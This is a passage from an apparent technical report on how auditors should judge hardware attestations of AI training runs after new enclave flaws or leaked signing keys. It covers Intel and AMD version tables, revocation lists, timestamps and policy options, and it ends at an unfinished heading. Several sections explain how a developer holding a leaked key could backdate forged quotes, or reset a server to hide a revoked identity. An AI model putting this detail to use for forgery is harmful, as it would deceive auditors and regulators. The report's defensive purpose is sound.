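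A machine can, however, derive the keys for levels below its current SVN. *SoK*, a study by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues of how SGX recovers from attacks, describes this for the older EPID platforms. Software needs the older keys, for example, to open files that it encrypted before an update. Similarly, if an owner installs new microcode but never fetches the new certificate, the machine keeps producing quotes at the old level. The version number in a certificate is therefore a minimum, and a quote at an old level does not prove that the machine lacked the fix.

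The auditor reads the TDX module's security version number (SVN) from the quote itself, so an attacker who can forge reports can forge that number too. The certification key does not depend on the module's version, so an owner who updates only the module does not need to register the machine again.

AMD binds the version to the key that signs the attestation report. The security processor in each AMD chip derives this key, the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), from a secret unique to the chip and from the SVNs of the firmware and microcode. AMD issues certificates for particular combinations of chip and versions. With Intel, the version-bound key certifies a second key, which signs the quotes. The effect is much the same, because older AMD firmware cannot derive the key for a newer version. The main difference for an auditor is that AMD does not turn the version numbers into a status,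 so the auditor has to find the lowest safe version in AMD's bulletin on the flaw and compare it with the versions in the report.

Both vendors' schemes depend on the underlying secret staying confidential. Anyone who extracts the secret itself, rather than just a key derived from it, can calculate the keys for every version, including versions not yet released.

### Two sets of tables, twelve months apart

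When Intel discloses a flaw, it releases new tables immediately as "early" and the same tables twelve months later as "standard". Verifiers get the standard tables by default, so the results most of them get do not change immediately. Scott_R_Intel presents this as a way to give customers more choice. Cloud companies need time to patch their machines, and if every unpatched host became OutOfDate on the day of disclosure, many services would stop working.

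The delay between the two releases is now twelve months, up from the six to eight weeks or so that Intel gave in August 2023. With two recoveries a year, one or two usually happen between the releases. Intel has therefore added a way to request the tables for a particular counter, and a list of the most recent counters that lets the auditor tell how far behind a given set of tables is.

Suppose the hosts in the invented run had version 1.5.16 of the TDX module and had otherwise installed everything that TCB-R 20 covers. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers, TCB-R 21 raised the required module version to 1.5.24. Intel published the early tables for it on 10 February 2026, 19 days before the run began, and plans to release them as standard on 10 February 2027. These dates give the following results, if no extra configuration or software changes are needed:

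| Date of the check | Early tables | Result | Standard tables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the run, 1 March to 9 April 2026 | TCB-R 21 | OutOfDate | TCB-R 18 | UpToDate |
| From 13 May 2026 | TCB-R 21 | OutOfDate | TCB-R 19 | UpToDate |
| From 12 August 2026 | TCB-R 21 or later | OutOfDate | TCB-R 20 | UpToDate |
| From 10 February 2027 | TCB-R 21 or later | OutOfDate | TCB-R 21 | OutOfDate |

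The auditor whose check passed in April must have used the standard tables, perhaps without knowing that there were others. Those tables were lenient because TCB-R 18 corresponds to updates from September and November 2024. A host that had installed no TDX fixes since then would also have passed.

The missing fixes were for flaws in the TDX module that Intel (2026) rated "high" in its 10 February advisory. Intel described one as a race condition (a timing fault) that might let someone who controls the host gain extra privileges. The date and description suggest this was the takeover flaw from Google and Intel's joint review. If so, the default check returned the best possible status for hosts that were vulnerable to it.

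On 11 August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the module, which affect version 1.5.28 and all earlier versions, including 1.5.24, on the same two generations of Xeon. The worst might let a privileged attacker read and alter protected data, but only through a complex attack. An auditor reviewing the invented run after that date should check Intel's service for a TCB-R 22. If Intel raises the required version for these flaws too, early tables will return OutOfDate even for a developer who had installed every available fix before the run began.

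Choosing which of these tables to apply to an old run is a policy decision, and it comes up again when the auditor decides whether the attestation still counts.

### Grace periods

Verifiers can add their own delays. Under the older EPID scheme, Intel's attestation service checked every quote and applied the same grace period to everyone, although some software companies wanted a longer one and others wanted none. Verifiers now download the collateral and check quotes themselves, so each can set its own grace period.

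Intel describes two ways to keep using old tables after new ones appear. A company can download the old tables the day before the new ones are released and use them until they expire, which typically gains 30 days. Or it can accept expired tables by having its software ignore the verification library's expiry warning. Both are reasonable for a cloud company that is busy patching its own machines. But a "passed" result from a developer's own verifier is very weak evidence for an auditor, because the tables may have been out of date when the check was run. The auditor should ask for the quotes and repeat the check.

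A third kind of grace period depends on the date of the TCB level. An Intel sample policy for Trust Authority accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after that date. Trust Authority applies new tables as soon as they appear, so the invented run's hosts would have been OutOfDate there from the start. If their TCB level is dated 12 August 2025, when TCB-R 20 was disclosed, the seven months ended on 12 March 2026, so the hosts would have passed on the first day of the run and failed on the twelfth.

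The sample policy compares the date with the time of the check, not the time the quote was made. This suits a live service, which checks a quote seconds after the machine produces it. If an auditor applies the policy to a finished run, it rejects every out-of-date host once enough months have passed, even one that was well within the limit during training. The auditor could use the date of the run instead of the time of the check, but would then need evidence of that date from outside the quote.

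### Processors that Intel no longer services

A machine can also lose its good status because its processor is old. Intel ends support for a processor in two stages. After the first date, it stops offering updates to the general market, though it may still supply them for a fee. After the second, which Intel calls the end of servicing lifetime, it stops both providing updates and examining the processor for vulnerabilities. From the next TCB recovery onwards, the newest tables give that processor no positive result.

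This makes sense for a live service, which shouldn't trust a processor that nobody is checking for flaws. For an old training run, the loss of status isn't evidence that anything went wrong during the run. Attestations from fully patched hosts will eventually fail against the newest tables, even if no one ever finds a flaw that affected those hosts. The auditor can recognise the cause because the result lists the document number INTEL-DOC-10001 instead of an ordinary security advisory.

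The end of servicing creates a second difficulty, which gets worse with time. Intel warns that it may not evaluate whether a new flaw affects retired processors, and that its list of affected processors may leave them out. If researchers discover a flaw in 2035 that goes back many processor generations, the auditor of a model trained in 2026 may have to rely on those researchers, or on tests with second-hand hardware, to learn whether the flaw affected the training run.

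### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

The delays have had practical consequences. SGX.Fail (van Schaik et al.) measured how quickly fixes reached machines and then examined two commercial products that relied on SGX.

The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched the files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were a device's first fix for one of six known SGX vulnerabilities. The typical manufacturer's median delay after disclosure was 52 days, with HP the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. These figures probably understate the delay, because they count only products that eventually received a fix and exclude the time owners took to install it. In a wider comparison that included updates unrelated to security, Intel microcode took a median of 61 days to reach a BIOS update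 and AMD microcode took 98.

Microsoft was often faster, and for three of the six vulnerabilities it distributed the microcode through Windows within a week. But Windows loaded the microcode too late in start-up to raise the security version number (SVN), so a machine could have the fix and still count as outdated. Intel has since introduced a way for operating systems to raise the SVN on newer platforms without a restart.

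The first product was Secret Network, a blockchain that offered private transactions. Every participating enclave held a copy of the same master key. A new machine received the key after passing attestation and could then decrypt every transaction since the chain began. On 9 August 2022, researchers and Intel disclosed flaws that could expose an enclave's data, including its keys. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still gave vulnerable machines its best status, then called TRUSTED. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with an affected processor, registered it, and extracted the master key.

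Intel had planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023, almost seven months after disclosure. After hearing from the researchers, it brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Secret Network stopped all new registrations on 4 October 2022. By then, anybody with an affected computer had had eight weeks to obtain a copy of the encrypted key, and could break the encryption at any later time.

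The website for the study *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* says there is no way to know for certain whether anyone obtained the key, and advises users to assume that their past transactions may be exposed. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4 percent of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That figure may be too low, because an attacker could have obtained the key through an existing node without registering the vulnerable machine on the blockchain.

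The second product, CyberLink's PowerDVD, plays high-definition films from disc and used SGX to protect the decryption keys. Intel's service correctly marked out-of-date machines, but CyberLink chose to accept them because most people who want to watch a film will not install a new BIOS first. Van Schaik and colleagues took the attestation key from such a machine, used it to run CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX, and obtained the keys for the discs.

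Both products used the EPID scheme. An auditor today can use the early tables from the day of disclosure instead of waiting for Intel's schedule, an option Secret Network lacked. However, a verifier that leaves the default unchanged will keep trusting vulnerable machines for twelve months, longer than the seven Intel had planned for Secret Network. Anyone who writes a verification policy can also still make the same choice as CyberLink.

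### What a changed status means for a finished run

If the auditor of the hypothetical run repeats the check against standard tables in February 2027, all the hosts will change from UpToDate to OutOfDate on the same day. The auditor can conclude that the hosts were reporting a version of the TDX module that lacked certain fixes, but the change is not evidence that anyone attacked them.

An OutOfDate result is still damaging if the developer ran the hosts, because the developer then had both access to them and a published flaw to exploit. For those hosts, the hardware no longer supports the claims about origin and exclusion, unless the advisory shows that the flaw could not have affected them.

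How much blame the developer deserves is a separate question that depends on the dates. A developer who started on 1 March with version 1.5.16 skipped a fix that had been public for 19 days. One who started with 1.5.24 had done everything possible and learned only in August that this version was flawed too. Intel employees found the August flaws, so anyone who exploited them in March would have had to discover them independently. Both developers may eventually receive the same status, but the second developer's attestation would have been harder to fake.

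## How leaked keys are revoked and machines given new ones

Raising version numbers works against a flaw that an update can fix, but it does little about a signing key already copied from a fully patched machine. A thief with the certification key can present the machine's genuine certificate, with its up-to-date version numbers, and write any TDX module version into the quote. The forged quote therefore gets as good a status as a genuine one.

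The next TCB recovery would eventually lower that status, but it would also lower the status of every honest machine at the same patch level. An update also doesn't destroy the old key. According to Intel's guide to servers with several processors, the microcode generates a key for the new version and adds it to the keys the server already stores. The thief's copy of the old key still matches the old certificate.

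If Intel can fix the flaw that leaked the key, the update at least prevents a second theft, and a copied key for the old version cannot sign for the new one. TEE.fail has no such fix, so an owner with the equipment can install every update and still extract the new key the same way.

To revoke a stolen key, Intel adds the machine's certificate to a signed list, and verifiers reject any quote that depends on that certificate. Without revocation, a thief could use the key for years, because Intel (2020) specifies that these certificates are valid for about seven years. The attestation key, which signs the quotes, has no certificate from Intel, so even if only that key leaks, Intel has to revoke the certificate of the certification key above it in the chain.

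### The check looks only at the serial number

Intel's Processor CA and Platform CA each publish a list of the machine certificates they have revoked. The root authority publishes a third list, which covers the authorities below it. To check a quote, the verifier finds the list from the authority that issued the quote's certificate and checks the signature on the list. It then searches the list for the certificate's serial number and rejects the quote if the number is there.

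The lists follow RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, which puts a revocation date next to each serial number. A verifier could in principle use that date to spare quotes from before the leak, but the open-source code doesn't do so. In *webpki/crl/mod.rs*, McCarney (2023) published a general-purpose check that looks up the serial number and returns an error for any match, without reading the date. *dcap-qvl 0.4.0*, a verifier for SGX and TDX quotes, calls that library. Another verifier, which includes the file *dcap_rs/types/cert.rs*, passes only the certificate and the list to its check, so the age of the quote can't affect the result. The rule amounts to this:

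the quote fails if serial(c) ∈ L for any certificate c in its chain

Here L is the list the verifier uses, regardless of when the quote was made. Even Intel's own library could hardly account for the quote's age automatically, because a quote carries no trusted date to compare with the date of revocation.

Suppose that someone copies the certification key of one host in the invented run in June 2026, and Intel revokes the certificate in September. The host did nothing wrong in March or April, yet its quotes from those months now fail. The results for different quotes are as follows:

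| Quote | With a list from April | With the list after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest quote from the host, signed in April | Passes | Fails |
| False quote, signed in June but dated April | Passes | Fails |
| Honest quote from another host | Passes | Passes |

The auditor needs other evidence to tell the genuine quote from the false one, because a verifier accepts both under the old list and rejects both under the new one. The training attestation depends on quotes from every host, so a verifier that requires all of them to pass will reject the attestation for the whole model.

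A machine's certificates for different patch levels have different serial numbers, so if Intel revokes only the certificate that a forger has used, quotes that the same machine signed at another patch level still pass verification. Passing is weak evidence that those quotes are genuine, because whoever could extract the key for one level may have been able to extract the keys for lower levels too. To exclude the machine completely, Intel has to revoke every certificate it has issued for that machine.

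Revoking an authority does far more damage than revoking one machine's certificate. Both McCarney's library, by default, and *dcap-qvl* check every certificate between the machine and the root. If Intel had to revoke its Platform CA, all quotes from the servers it certified would fail at once, including quotes from runs that nobody had tampered with. Intel signs the root certificate with the root key itself, so no higher authority can revoke it. To stop trusting it, verifiers would have to remove it from their software.

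### The TEE.fail bot of November 2025

Intel had to publicly revoke a leaked key soon after the TEE.fail disclosure of 28 October 2025. Chuang and colleagues had built an automated bot that issued false quotes signed with a genuine attestation key. Anyone who received a quote could confirm that it passed an ordinary verifier, and the bot came with a zip file containing a sample verification tool.

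Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. In a notice on its customer forum, Intel asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their list was issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, twelve days after the disclosure. The notice gave addresses for the Platform CA's list on three versions of Intel's service. With the new list, a quote from the bot should fail verification.

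The sample tool in the zip file kept accepting the bot's quotes because it contained a copy of the old list and never fetched a new one. The notice identifies no other verifier with this problem, and Intel did not report that a working service had accepted a false quote. But any verifier that kept an old copy of the list would also keep accepting the bot's quotes.

Many verifiers keep copies of the revocation list. Intel supplies a reference caching service so that data centres can attest enclaves without depending on Intel's servers, and its *API Specification for PCCS* includes a request for the list. A copy also lets a verifier work when its internet connection is down, but it can miss recent revocations. Under the 30-day lifetime that Intel now gives its collateral, a verifier that downloaded the list on the morning of 9 November could have kept accepting the bot's quotes until about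 9 December, because its copy would not have expired.

Some verifiers may go much longer without a new revocation list, because McCarney's library doesn't check by default whether a list has expired. A developer who keeps the default can use the same copy forever. *dcap-qvl* turns the expiry check on. An auditor should ask whether the check was on before accepting someone else's passing result.

Even the expiry check in *dcap-qvl* uses whatever date the caller supplies. An auditor who enters a date in April 2026 and supplies that month's revocation list can reproduce the original verdict, but a developer can do the same to make a revoked quote look valid. If the auditor enters the April date but supplies the current list, the quote still fails because its certificate's serial number is on that list.

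Reproducing the April verdict can show whether the original auditor made a mistake, but it requires the April revocation list. Intel's revocation list service lets the auditor choose the authority and file format but not a date, so if nobody saved the list in April, the auditor cannot get it from this service later.

### Leaks that nobody reports

Intel could revoke the bot's key because its makers had made the bot public. A false quote comes with the certificate needed to verify it, so anyone who obtained one could read the certificate's serial number. A developer who wants to forge a training attestation has no reason to publish false quotes. Showing one to a single auditor may be enough, and the key can stay off the revocation list indefinitely.

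Intel would also find it hard to notice misuse, because it no longer sees the quotes that verifiers check. If a key were used to sign quotes on two computers at once, the verifiers would have to compare their records to discover it. Intel therefore depends largely on others to find evidence of misuse, and it invites anyone who suspects that a genuine key has been misused to contact its product security team.

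An auditor of a training run can look for some of that evidence. Two attestations under the same certificate may describe work that one machine could not have done in the time. A data-centre operator's records may show that the server was switched off when it was supposedly training. But a careful forger would avoid such contradictions, so a quote may be false even if the auditor finds none.

The person who steals a key may not be the machine's current owner. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key months or years before a customer installs the machine, and use it later. A developer who buys second-hand servers could run an honest training job without knowing that a previous owner can still sign with the machines' keys.

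Intel's own records are another possible source of a leak. When an owner registers a multi-processor server directly, Intel's registration service stores the platform's keys encrypted. Under indirect registration, it uses the keys to produce a certificate and then discards them. In the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual suggests that a government could secretly compel a chipmaker to hand over keys, but calls this speculative. No documented case supports it. A developer worried about this can choose indirect registration, and an auditor can tell which method was used from a flag in an old certificate.

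A certificate's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that its key had not leaked. It shows only that Intel had not revoked the certificate when it issued the list. This matters most when the developer owned the hosts, because the developer would be the least likely to report a stolen key.

### How AMD, NVIDIA and EPID differ

AMD also uses certificate revocation lists, and its certificate specification for SEV-SNP (AMD, 2023) follows the same RFC 5280 standard as Intel's. As with Intel, an auditor of an AMD run must therefore check how old the list was and whether anyone had reported the leak. But many of the AMD flaws described so far, including Fabricked, let a host obtain false reports without extracting the chip's key. In those cases, raising the version number helps more than revocation, because the chip can stay in service once its owner has installed the fix.

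NVIDIA runs an online status service for its GPUs' certificates. A verifier queries the service about a particular certificate and receives a signed response, rather than downloading a list. Querying every time avoids the problem of an old list but requires a connection to the service. The drawback for an old training run is that each saved response covers only one certificate, while a single saved list covers every machine whose certificate came from the same authority. If nobody kept the responses from April, the auditor can query the GPUs' certificates today but can't show what the service would have returned then.

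Neither method would have detected the borrowed GPU attestation in TEE.fail, because that GPU's key had not leaked and NVIDIA had no reason to revoke it.

Because EPID quotes were anonymous, Intel revoked their keys using two lists. One contained leaked private keys that someone had given to Intel. The other contained signatures from keys that Intel only suspected had leaked, so it could revoke a key it had never seen if it had one of that key's signatures. Intel can revoke today's certificates using only their serial numbers.

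### New keys by factory reset

The owner of a server whose key has leaked may not have to discard the server. On Intel's multi-processor platforms, the certification key depends on platform keys that the server generates at random when it is first assembled. The BIOS keeps these platform keys in flash memory, encrypted separately for each processor. A factory reset of the SGX settings deletes them.

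At the next start, the microcode finds no stored keys, so it generates new random ones and a new manifest, which the owner sends to Intel's registration service. The service checks that every processor is genuine and in good standing, and can then issue certificates for what Intel calls a new platform instance. The hardware now has a new identity, and the old certification key cannot sign for it.

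The platform keys survive smaller changes, such as moving the processors to different sockets or removing one of them. They also survive an ordinary TCB recovery. A second-hand server may therefore still have the keys it had under its previous owner. A second-hand processor in a new motherboard is less of a concern, because the old platform keys remain in the old board's flash memory.

Some machines derive their keys from a secret that is fixed in the chip and cannot be reset. Older single-processor SGX platforms derive their certification key this way, and AMD processors do the same for their version-bound key, the VCEK.

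A reset protects the server's future quotes only if the attacker can't repeat the theft. Elod asks whether an owner could combine re-provisioning with a physical inspection and a locked enclosure. The owner should inspect and lock the server before resetting it, because someone who still has access to the memory could extract the new key too.

The owner also has to get the old certificate revoked, since Intel's description of the reset includes no step that does this. Until Intel adds the certificate to the revocation list, a thief can keep producing quotes under the server's old identity, even though the server no longer uses it. The Ritual essay describes a partial remedy, in which verifiers accept only platform identities that a data-centre operator has endorsed. The reset changes the identity, so the operator's old endorsement no longer applies.

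A reset can also hide a machine's history from an auditor. A developer whose host has had its certificate revoked could reset the host and apply for a new one. Intel can prevent this by revoking the separate certificates it uses to recognise individual processors, which makes the registration service refuse the platform. But Intel's notice about the TEE.fail bot mentions only the revocation lists used to check quotes. So a new certificate with a good status is not evidence that the same hardware behaved properly in an earlier run.

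The reset does not change existing quotes. Their signatures still depend on the old certificate and fail as soon as that certificate is on the list. The server also cannot usefully re-sign the old attestation. It could put a hash of the saved weights and training records in a new quote, but that would show only that the files existed after the reset, not that an enclave had produced the weights in March and April.

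A hasty reset can make the old run harder to check. The server's platform identifier comes from its platform keys, so an inspector who visits the data centre after the reset will find an identifier that doesn't match the one in the old certificate. SGX enclaves also derive the keys for their sealed files partly from the platform keys, so they can't open those files after a reset. Before resetting a host from the invented run, the developer should move any training records out of sealed storage and have the operator record the host's old identifier.

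## Deciding whether an old attestation still counts

An auditor who finds a revoked certificate or an OutOfDate host knows that something has gone wrong, but still has to decide how much to trust the old attestation. That depends mostly on whether the attestation existed before anyone could have exploited the flaw. One that did deserves more trust than one that first appeared afterwards, but a quote contains no date that would distinguish them.

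Oasis' *quote.rs*, code that a blockchain project uses to read Intel quotes, reads a TDX format with no field for when the quote was signed. The header holds a version number, the types of key and enclave, an identifier for the quoting enclave's vendor, and a field for user data. The measurements, component versions and report data follow. The software still has to return a timestamp for each quote, so it uses the issue date of the Intel table that came with the quote. That may be good enough for a live network, but an auditor can't use it to date the quote, since anyone can put a new quote next to an older table.

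Someone with a leaked key can therefore backdate a quote. In the invented run, a thief who copies a host's certification key in June 2026 can make up a training history, hash it, sign the result and claim that the run ended on 9 April. A quote's contents can show only the earliest date it could have been made. If it contains a random challenge that the auditor chose on 5 April, for example, nobody can have made it before then. To rule out backdating, the auditor needs evidence that the quote already existed by a certain day. That evidence has to come from outside the quote, because a forger in June can copy in anything that was available in April.

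The signature doesn't help either, because a host that nobody updates between April and June signs with the same key in both months. According to Intel's documentation for SGX quotes, the quoting enclave derives its attestation key from a hardware secret and the current patch level, so that it can regenerate the same key without storing it.

### What a trusted timestamp settles

The missing evidence has to come from outside the enclave. On 10 April the developer can hash the finished attestation and send the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service receives only the hash, which reveals nothing about the run. The developer can instead enter the hash in a public log. Each new entry changes a running hash of the whole log, and other people keep copies of that running hash, so the log's operator can't backdate an entry without somebody noticing.

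Let τ be the time on the timestamp and λ the earliest time at which anyone outside the chip could have had the key. Then:

if τ < λ, nobody forged the quote with the leaked key

Someone who stole the signing key in June can still sign a quote for a training run in April, but cannot get an April timestamp for it. A publisher with two conflicting attestations for one model can therefore disregard the one that has no timestamp from before the leak.

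The developer's timestamp should cover the quote and the list of hashes behind it. A timestamp on the weights alone shows only that the weights existed in April, and somebody could still sign a new quote about them in June. A dishonest developer could also obtain private timestamps for two contradictory attestations in April and later produce whichever is convenient. A public log makes this riskier for the developer if every entry names the model, because an auditor can search for the other attestation.

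How much the timestamp proves depends on how well the auditor knows λ. If the developer rented the hosts, the cloud company's records may show that nobody opened the server before June. If the developer owned the hosts, λ could be the day they were delivered, because the developer could have used TEE.fail from then on. A timestamp from April doesn't rule out forgery by someone who already had the key in February.

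A timestamp also doesn't rule out tampering during the run. Suppose the operator of a host with an unpatched TDX module took over the virtual machine on 20 March, added some documents and let training continue. The quote of 9 April would have a genuine signature over false hashes, and the timestamping service would correctly date it 10 April. For this kind of flaw, the auditor needs to know whether the host was vulnerable during training.

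### The exposure window opens before disclosure

The exposure window is the period in which someone could have used a flaw against a particular host. It opens when the host first has the flawed part. For a fault in the chip's design that is the day the machine goes into service, and for a fault in the TDX module it is the day the owner loads the affected version. It closes when the owner installs a fix that works. If the run lasts from a to b, and the window from o to c, then:

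the run is exposed if o < b and a < c

This rule does not use the date of the vendor's bulletin. An auditor who starts the window on the day of public disclosure can miss most of it, as with Downfall, a flaw that let one program read another's data on the same Intel processor core. Moghimi (2023) says in *Downfall* that he reported it to Intel on 24 August 2022 and that Intel asked him to keep it secret until August 2023, almost a year later. He told TechTarget, in *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips*, that it took this long to study the flaw and its implications. Affected processors had been on sale since 2014.

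SGX enclaves were vulnerable too if the attacker controlled the operating system, as a developer always does on its own machines. Intel confirmed to Moghimi that its earlier fixes did not stop the attack. A developer who trained a model inside SGX in the spring of 2023, on a fully updated server, could have passed every check and still been able to read the enclave's keys.

Moghimi needed two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys. He explains that an attack looks much like an ordinary program and that off-the-shelf antivirus software cannot detect it. An auditor therefore learns very little from the absence of alarms in a data centre's logs from that spring.

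How far back to look depends on whom the auditor suspects. Anyone who exploited Downfall before the summer of 2022 would have had to discover it independently. During the embargo, Intel, Moghimi and anyone they had told knew about it. After disclosure, anybody could read the paper and download the code. A small company that trained a model in 2021 probably did not know about the flaw, but a developer backed by a state intelligence service might have. The auditor should record the whole period of exposure and mark the part after disclosure, when exploiting the flaw took much less skill.

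The vulnerability window can close before or after disclosure, so each host needs its own dates. When Downfall became public, SC Media reported Moghimi as saying that some specialised patches, including those for SGX, would not be ready until the following month. The survey in SGX.Fail found that some products received fixes before disclosure.

The version numbers in a quote describe the host at the moment of signing, so they can be misleading after a long run. An owner can replace the TDX module while virtual machines keep running, so a host could have been vulnerable until 30 March and report the fixed version on 9 April. Intel's status for this case, TDRelaunchAdvised, means that the module is current but the virtual machine started under an older one. Intel lists the status in the guide to its appraisal engine, the program that compares verification results with a policy. The auditor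 should count such a run as exposed up to the day of the update.

### Checking the quote twice

The auditor should check every quote against both the collateral that was current when the host signed the quote and today's collateral. The older set shows what a careful person could have known in April, and today's adds what Intel has made public since.

| With April's collateral | With today's collateral | What the auditor can conclude |
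|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Intel has published nothing against the host, though undisclosed flaws and physical attacks remain possible |
| Passes | OutOfDate | Intel has since required a fix that the host lacked, or has stopped servicing the processor |
| Passes | Revoked | Intel has since revoked the key, so the quote needs a timestamp from before the leak |
| OutOfDate | OutOfDate | Intel had already published the fix, and the host ran without it |
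| OutOfDate | Passes | Intel probably corrected an error in its tables, or one of the copies is wrong |
| Invalid signature | Invalid signature | The quote is false, or somebody damaged the file |

The choice between early and standard tables matters most in the April check, because hosts running version 1.5.16 of the module pass with one set and fail with the other. The early tables are fairer here because the auditor wants to know what the developer could have done.

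The April collateral may well come from the developer, who has the strongest reason to keep it. Intel signs the tables and lists, so the developer can't alter them, but it can choose the most favourable ones, such as an older revocation list that had not yet expired. Intel's appraisal engine lets the auditor set minimum numbers for the revocation lists and for the counter of TCB recoveries, and rejects anything lower. An auditor who knows the numbers that were current on 9 April can use these settings to catch a stale copy. Intel's verifier also returns an error if the table is too old to include the TDX module that the host was running.

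All five verifiers in the next table accept a date in the past, but they treat it differently.

| Verifier | What happens when the caller supplies a past date |
|---|---|
| Intel's SGX quote library | It reports expired collateral separately and still returns a status |
| Intel's appraisal engine | It marks collateral that had expired by that date and applies the auditor's policy |
| *dcap-qvl 0.3.0* | It refuses a table that had expired by that date but doesn't check whether Intel issued the table later |
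| Oasis' code | It checks certificates as of that date, rejects OutOfDate hosts and returns the table's issue date as the timestamp |
| Debian's *verify.go*, for AMD | It checks certificates as of that date but never looks for the individual chip on the revocation list |

None of these programs can verify the date, so the auditor should take it from a trusted timestamp, not from the developer's cover letter. For strict verification, Intel's documentation recommends supplying a trusted current time and accepting only a clean result with unexpired collateral. A check as of April deliberately departs from that advice, and an auditor who reports an April pass should always report today's result with it.

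Google's programmers wrote in a comment in their AMD verifier, which Debian distributes, that after discussions with AMD they did not expect it ever to revoke an individual chip's key, because higher version numbers are supposed to replace the old certificates. If they are right, an auditor may never find a stolen AMD chip key on any revocation list. The second check would then have to rely on AMD's bulletins and on evidence from outside AMD.

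The auditor also needs a limit on how old an OutOfDate host's TCB level can be. Intel's grace periods suit live services, but another setting in the appraisal engine fits a finished run better. It rejects hosts whose TCB level is older than a fixed date. If the auditor of the invented run sets that date to 10 February 2026, a host at the August 2025 level fails whether the auditor runs the check this year or in 2030.

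### What code signing does about leaked keys

Software companies had to deal with old signatures long before anyone attested a training run. A company signs each program it releases so that customers can check where it came from. If the signing key leaks, the certificate authority revokes the certificate, and every program signed with that key comes under suspicion. To prevent this, companies get a trusted timestamp for each signature when they make it. A signature can then survive the revocation only if its timestamp predates the compromise.

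Sigstore's *package verify*, a library for checking signed software, follows this approach. One of its functions checks a certificate using a time recorded by an outside observer. Another searches public logs for the signature and lets the caller set the minimum number of entries required.

The certificate standard that Intel and AMD use also lets a revocation entry include the date of a compromise, called the invalidity date, as well as the revocation date. nsoftware's *TElInvalidityDateCRLExtension class*, a manual page for programmers, quotes the original definition: the known or suspected date of the key's compromise, which may be earlier than the date the authority processed the revocation. The IETF kept this field in RFC 5280, the current version of the standard.

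Suppose Intel learns in September of the key copied from one of the invented run's hosts in June. It could enter 9 September as the revocation date and 1 June as the invalidity date. An auditor could then keep accepting that host's quotes if they had timestamps from April. But the auditor would have to make this exception by hand, since the open-source verifiers ignore the dates on the list. Software may skip the invalidity date because it is defined as non-critical. In its appraisal guide, Intel also tells policy writers never to accept the status Revoked, which is sound advice for a live service because it needs keys that are still good.

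Authorities don't all record a compromise in the same way. Mozilla's rules for the authorities that Firefox trusts, *CA/Revocation Reasons*, tell them to move the revocation date back if they find that the compromise happened earlier. Mozilla acknowledges that this is an exception to the practice in RFC 5280. A date on a revocation list may therefore be the day of the leak or the day someone dealt with it, and the auditor has to find out which.

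### Where the comparison breaks down

The code-signing rule assumes that the key was safe until a certain day. That is reasonable for a software company whose key leaked in a break-in, because signatures made before the break-in are still trustworthy. A flaw in an enclave, however, may have existed since the factory made the chip. For Downfall, an accurate invalidity date would have been the day each processor went on sale, so every quote from nine years of processors would have come after it.

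Code signing also treats the key's owner as the victim. The company wants the leak found and dated correctly because forged programs harm its customers. With a training attestation, the auditor suspects the developer, who may own the machine that holds the key. A developer who extracted the key in February to falsify a run could report a theft in June, submit its false quotes with their April timestamps, and ask for the same leniency as a software company. The auditor would then be relying on the developer's own account for the date of the leak.

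A signature on a program certifies that the company released this file, which was either true or false at the moment of signing. A training attestation covers 40 days of computation, so the host may have changed the data on day 20 even if a genuine quoting enclave signed the attestation on time with a key that never leaked.

The code-signing precedent therefore fits well when someone other than the developer took the key, the theft happened after the run, independent evidence shows when it happened, and the attestation already had a timestamp. An auditor can then follow the software industry's practice without much worry. Code signing offers no precedent for handling flaws that allowed tampering during the run.

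### Discard, accept or suspend

A regulator or customer has three general options for attestations affected by a new flaw: discard them all, accept those that were valid when the host signed them, or suspend them until someone re-verifies the run.

Discarding all the old attestations avoids arguments over which ones still count. The auditor doesn't have to work out when a key leaked or who knew about an embargoed flaw, and the developer gains nothing by inventing a convenient date. It also gives developers a good reason to keep evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware. This policy is easy to defend when the stakes are high and the developer owned the machines.

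A blanket rule would apply too often. With two TCB recoveries a year, an attestation from a perfectly maintained machine might last about six months under the early tables and about eighteen under the standard ones, and many models stay in use for longer. The rule would also reject claims the flaw didn't affect, such as the origin of the data when the flaw only leaked memory. After discarding the attestation, the regulator would have only the developer's word, which is worse evidence than an attestation from a host with a known weakness.

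One argument for accepting any attestation that was valid when it was issued is that a developer can only install fixes that exist. A company that did everything Intel asked in March has a fair complaint if a discovery in August invalidates its attestation. Contracts and approvals also need some stability, because nobody will build a product on a model whose attestation may lapse twice a year. Accepting old attestations is sensible for a low-risk model trained on a large cloud company's machines, where an attacker would have needed an accomplice inside the company.

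The policy's weakness is that "valid" means only that Intel's tables listed no problem, and the default tables let the invented run pass in April despite a published flaw. A stricter version of the policy, using the early tables, would fix this but would not help while a flaw is under embargo. Anyone who learned of the flaw during the embargo could falsify a run and obtain an attestation that the policy would accept permanently.

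Suspending the attestation avoids either accepting it as proof or dismissing it as worthless. Intel's own verifier similarly treats an invalid signature or a revoked key on a live machine as a terminal result, whereas OutOfDate is non-terminal and needs "more analysis" before anyone trusts the enclave. For an old run, that analysis would be to re-verify the run by replay or cryptographic proof.

Re-verification costs money, and it may be impossible if the developer has deleted the data or never saved the intermediate checkpoints. The attestation could then stay suspended indefinitely, which would suit a developer who expects everyone to lose interest. It is also unclear what should happen to a model that is already in use. Switching it off for months because of a flaw that may never have been exploited seems harsh, but letting it run makes the suspension look like a formality.

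Suspension is still the best default when a flaw might have let the developer alter the run, provided it has a deadline. If nobody has re-verified the run by then, the auditor should treat the doubtful claims as unsupported. The other two policies fit narrower cases. The auditor should keep accepting the attestation if the flaw couldn't have affected the run, and reject it if a key has leaked and the quotes have no timestamp.

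### Four verdicts

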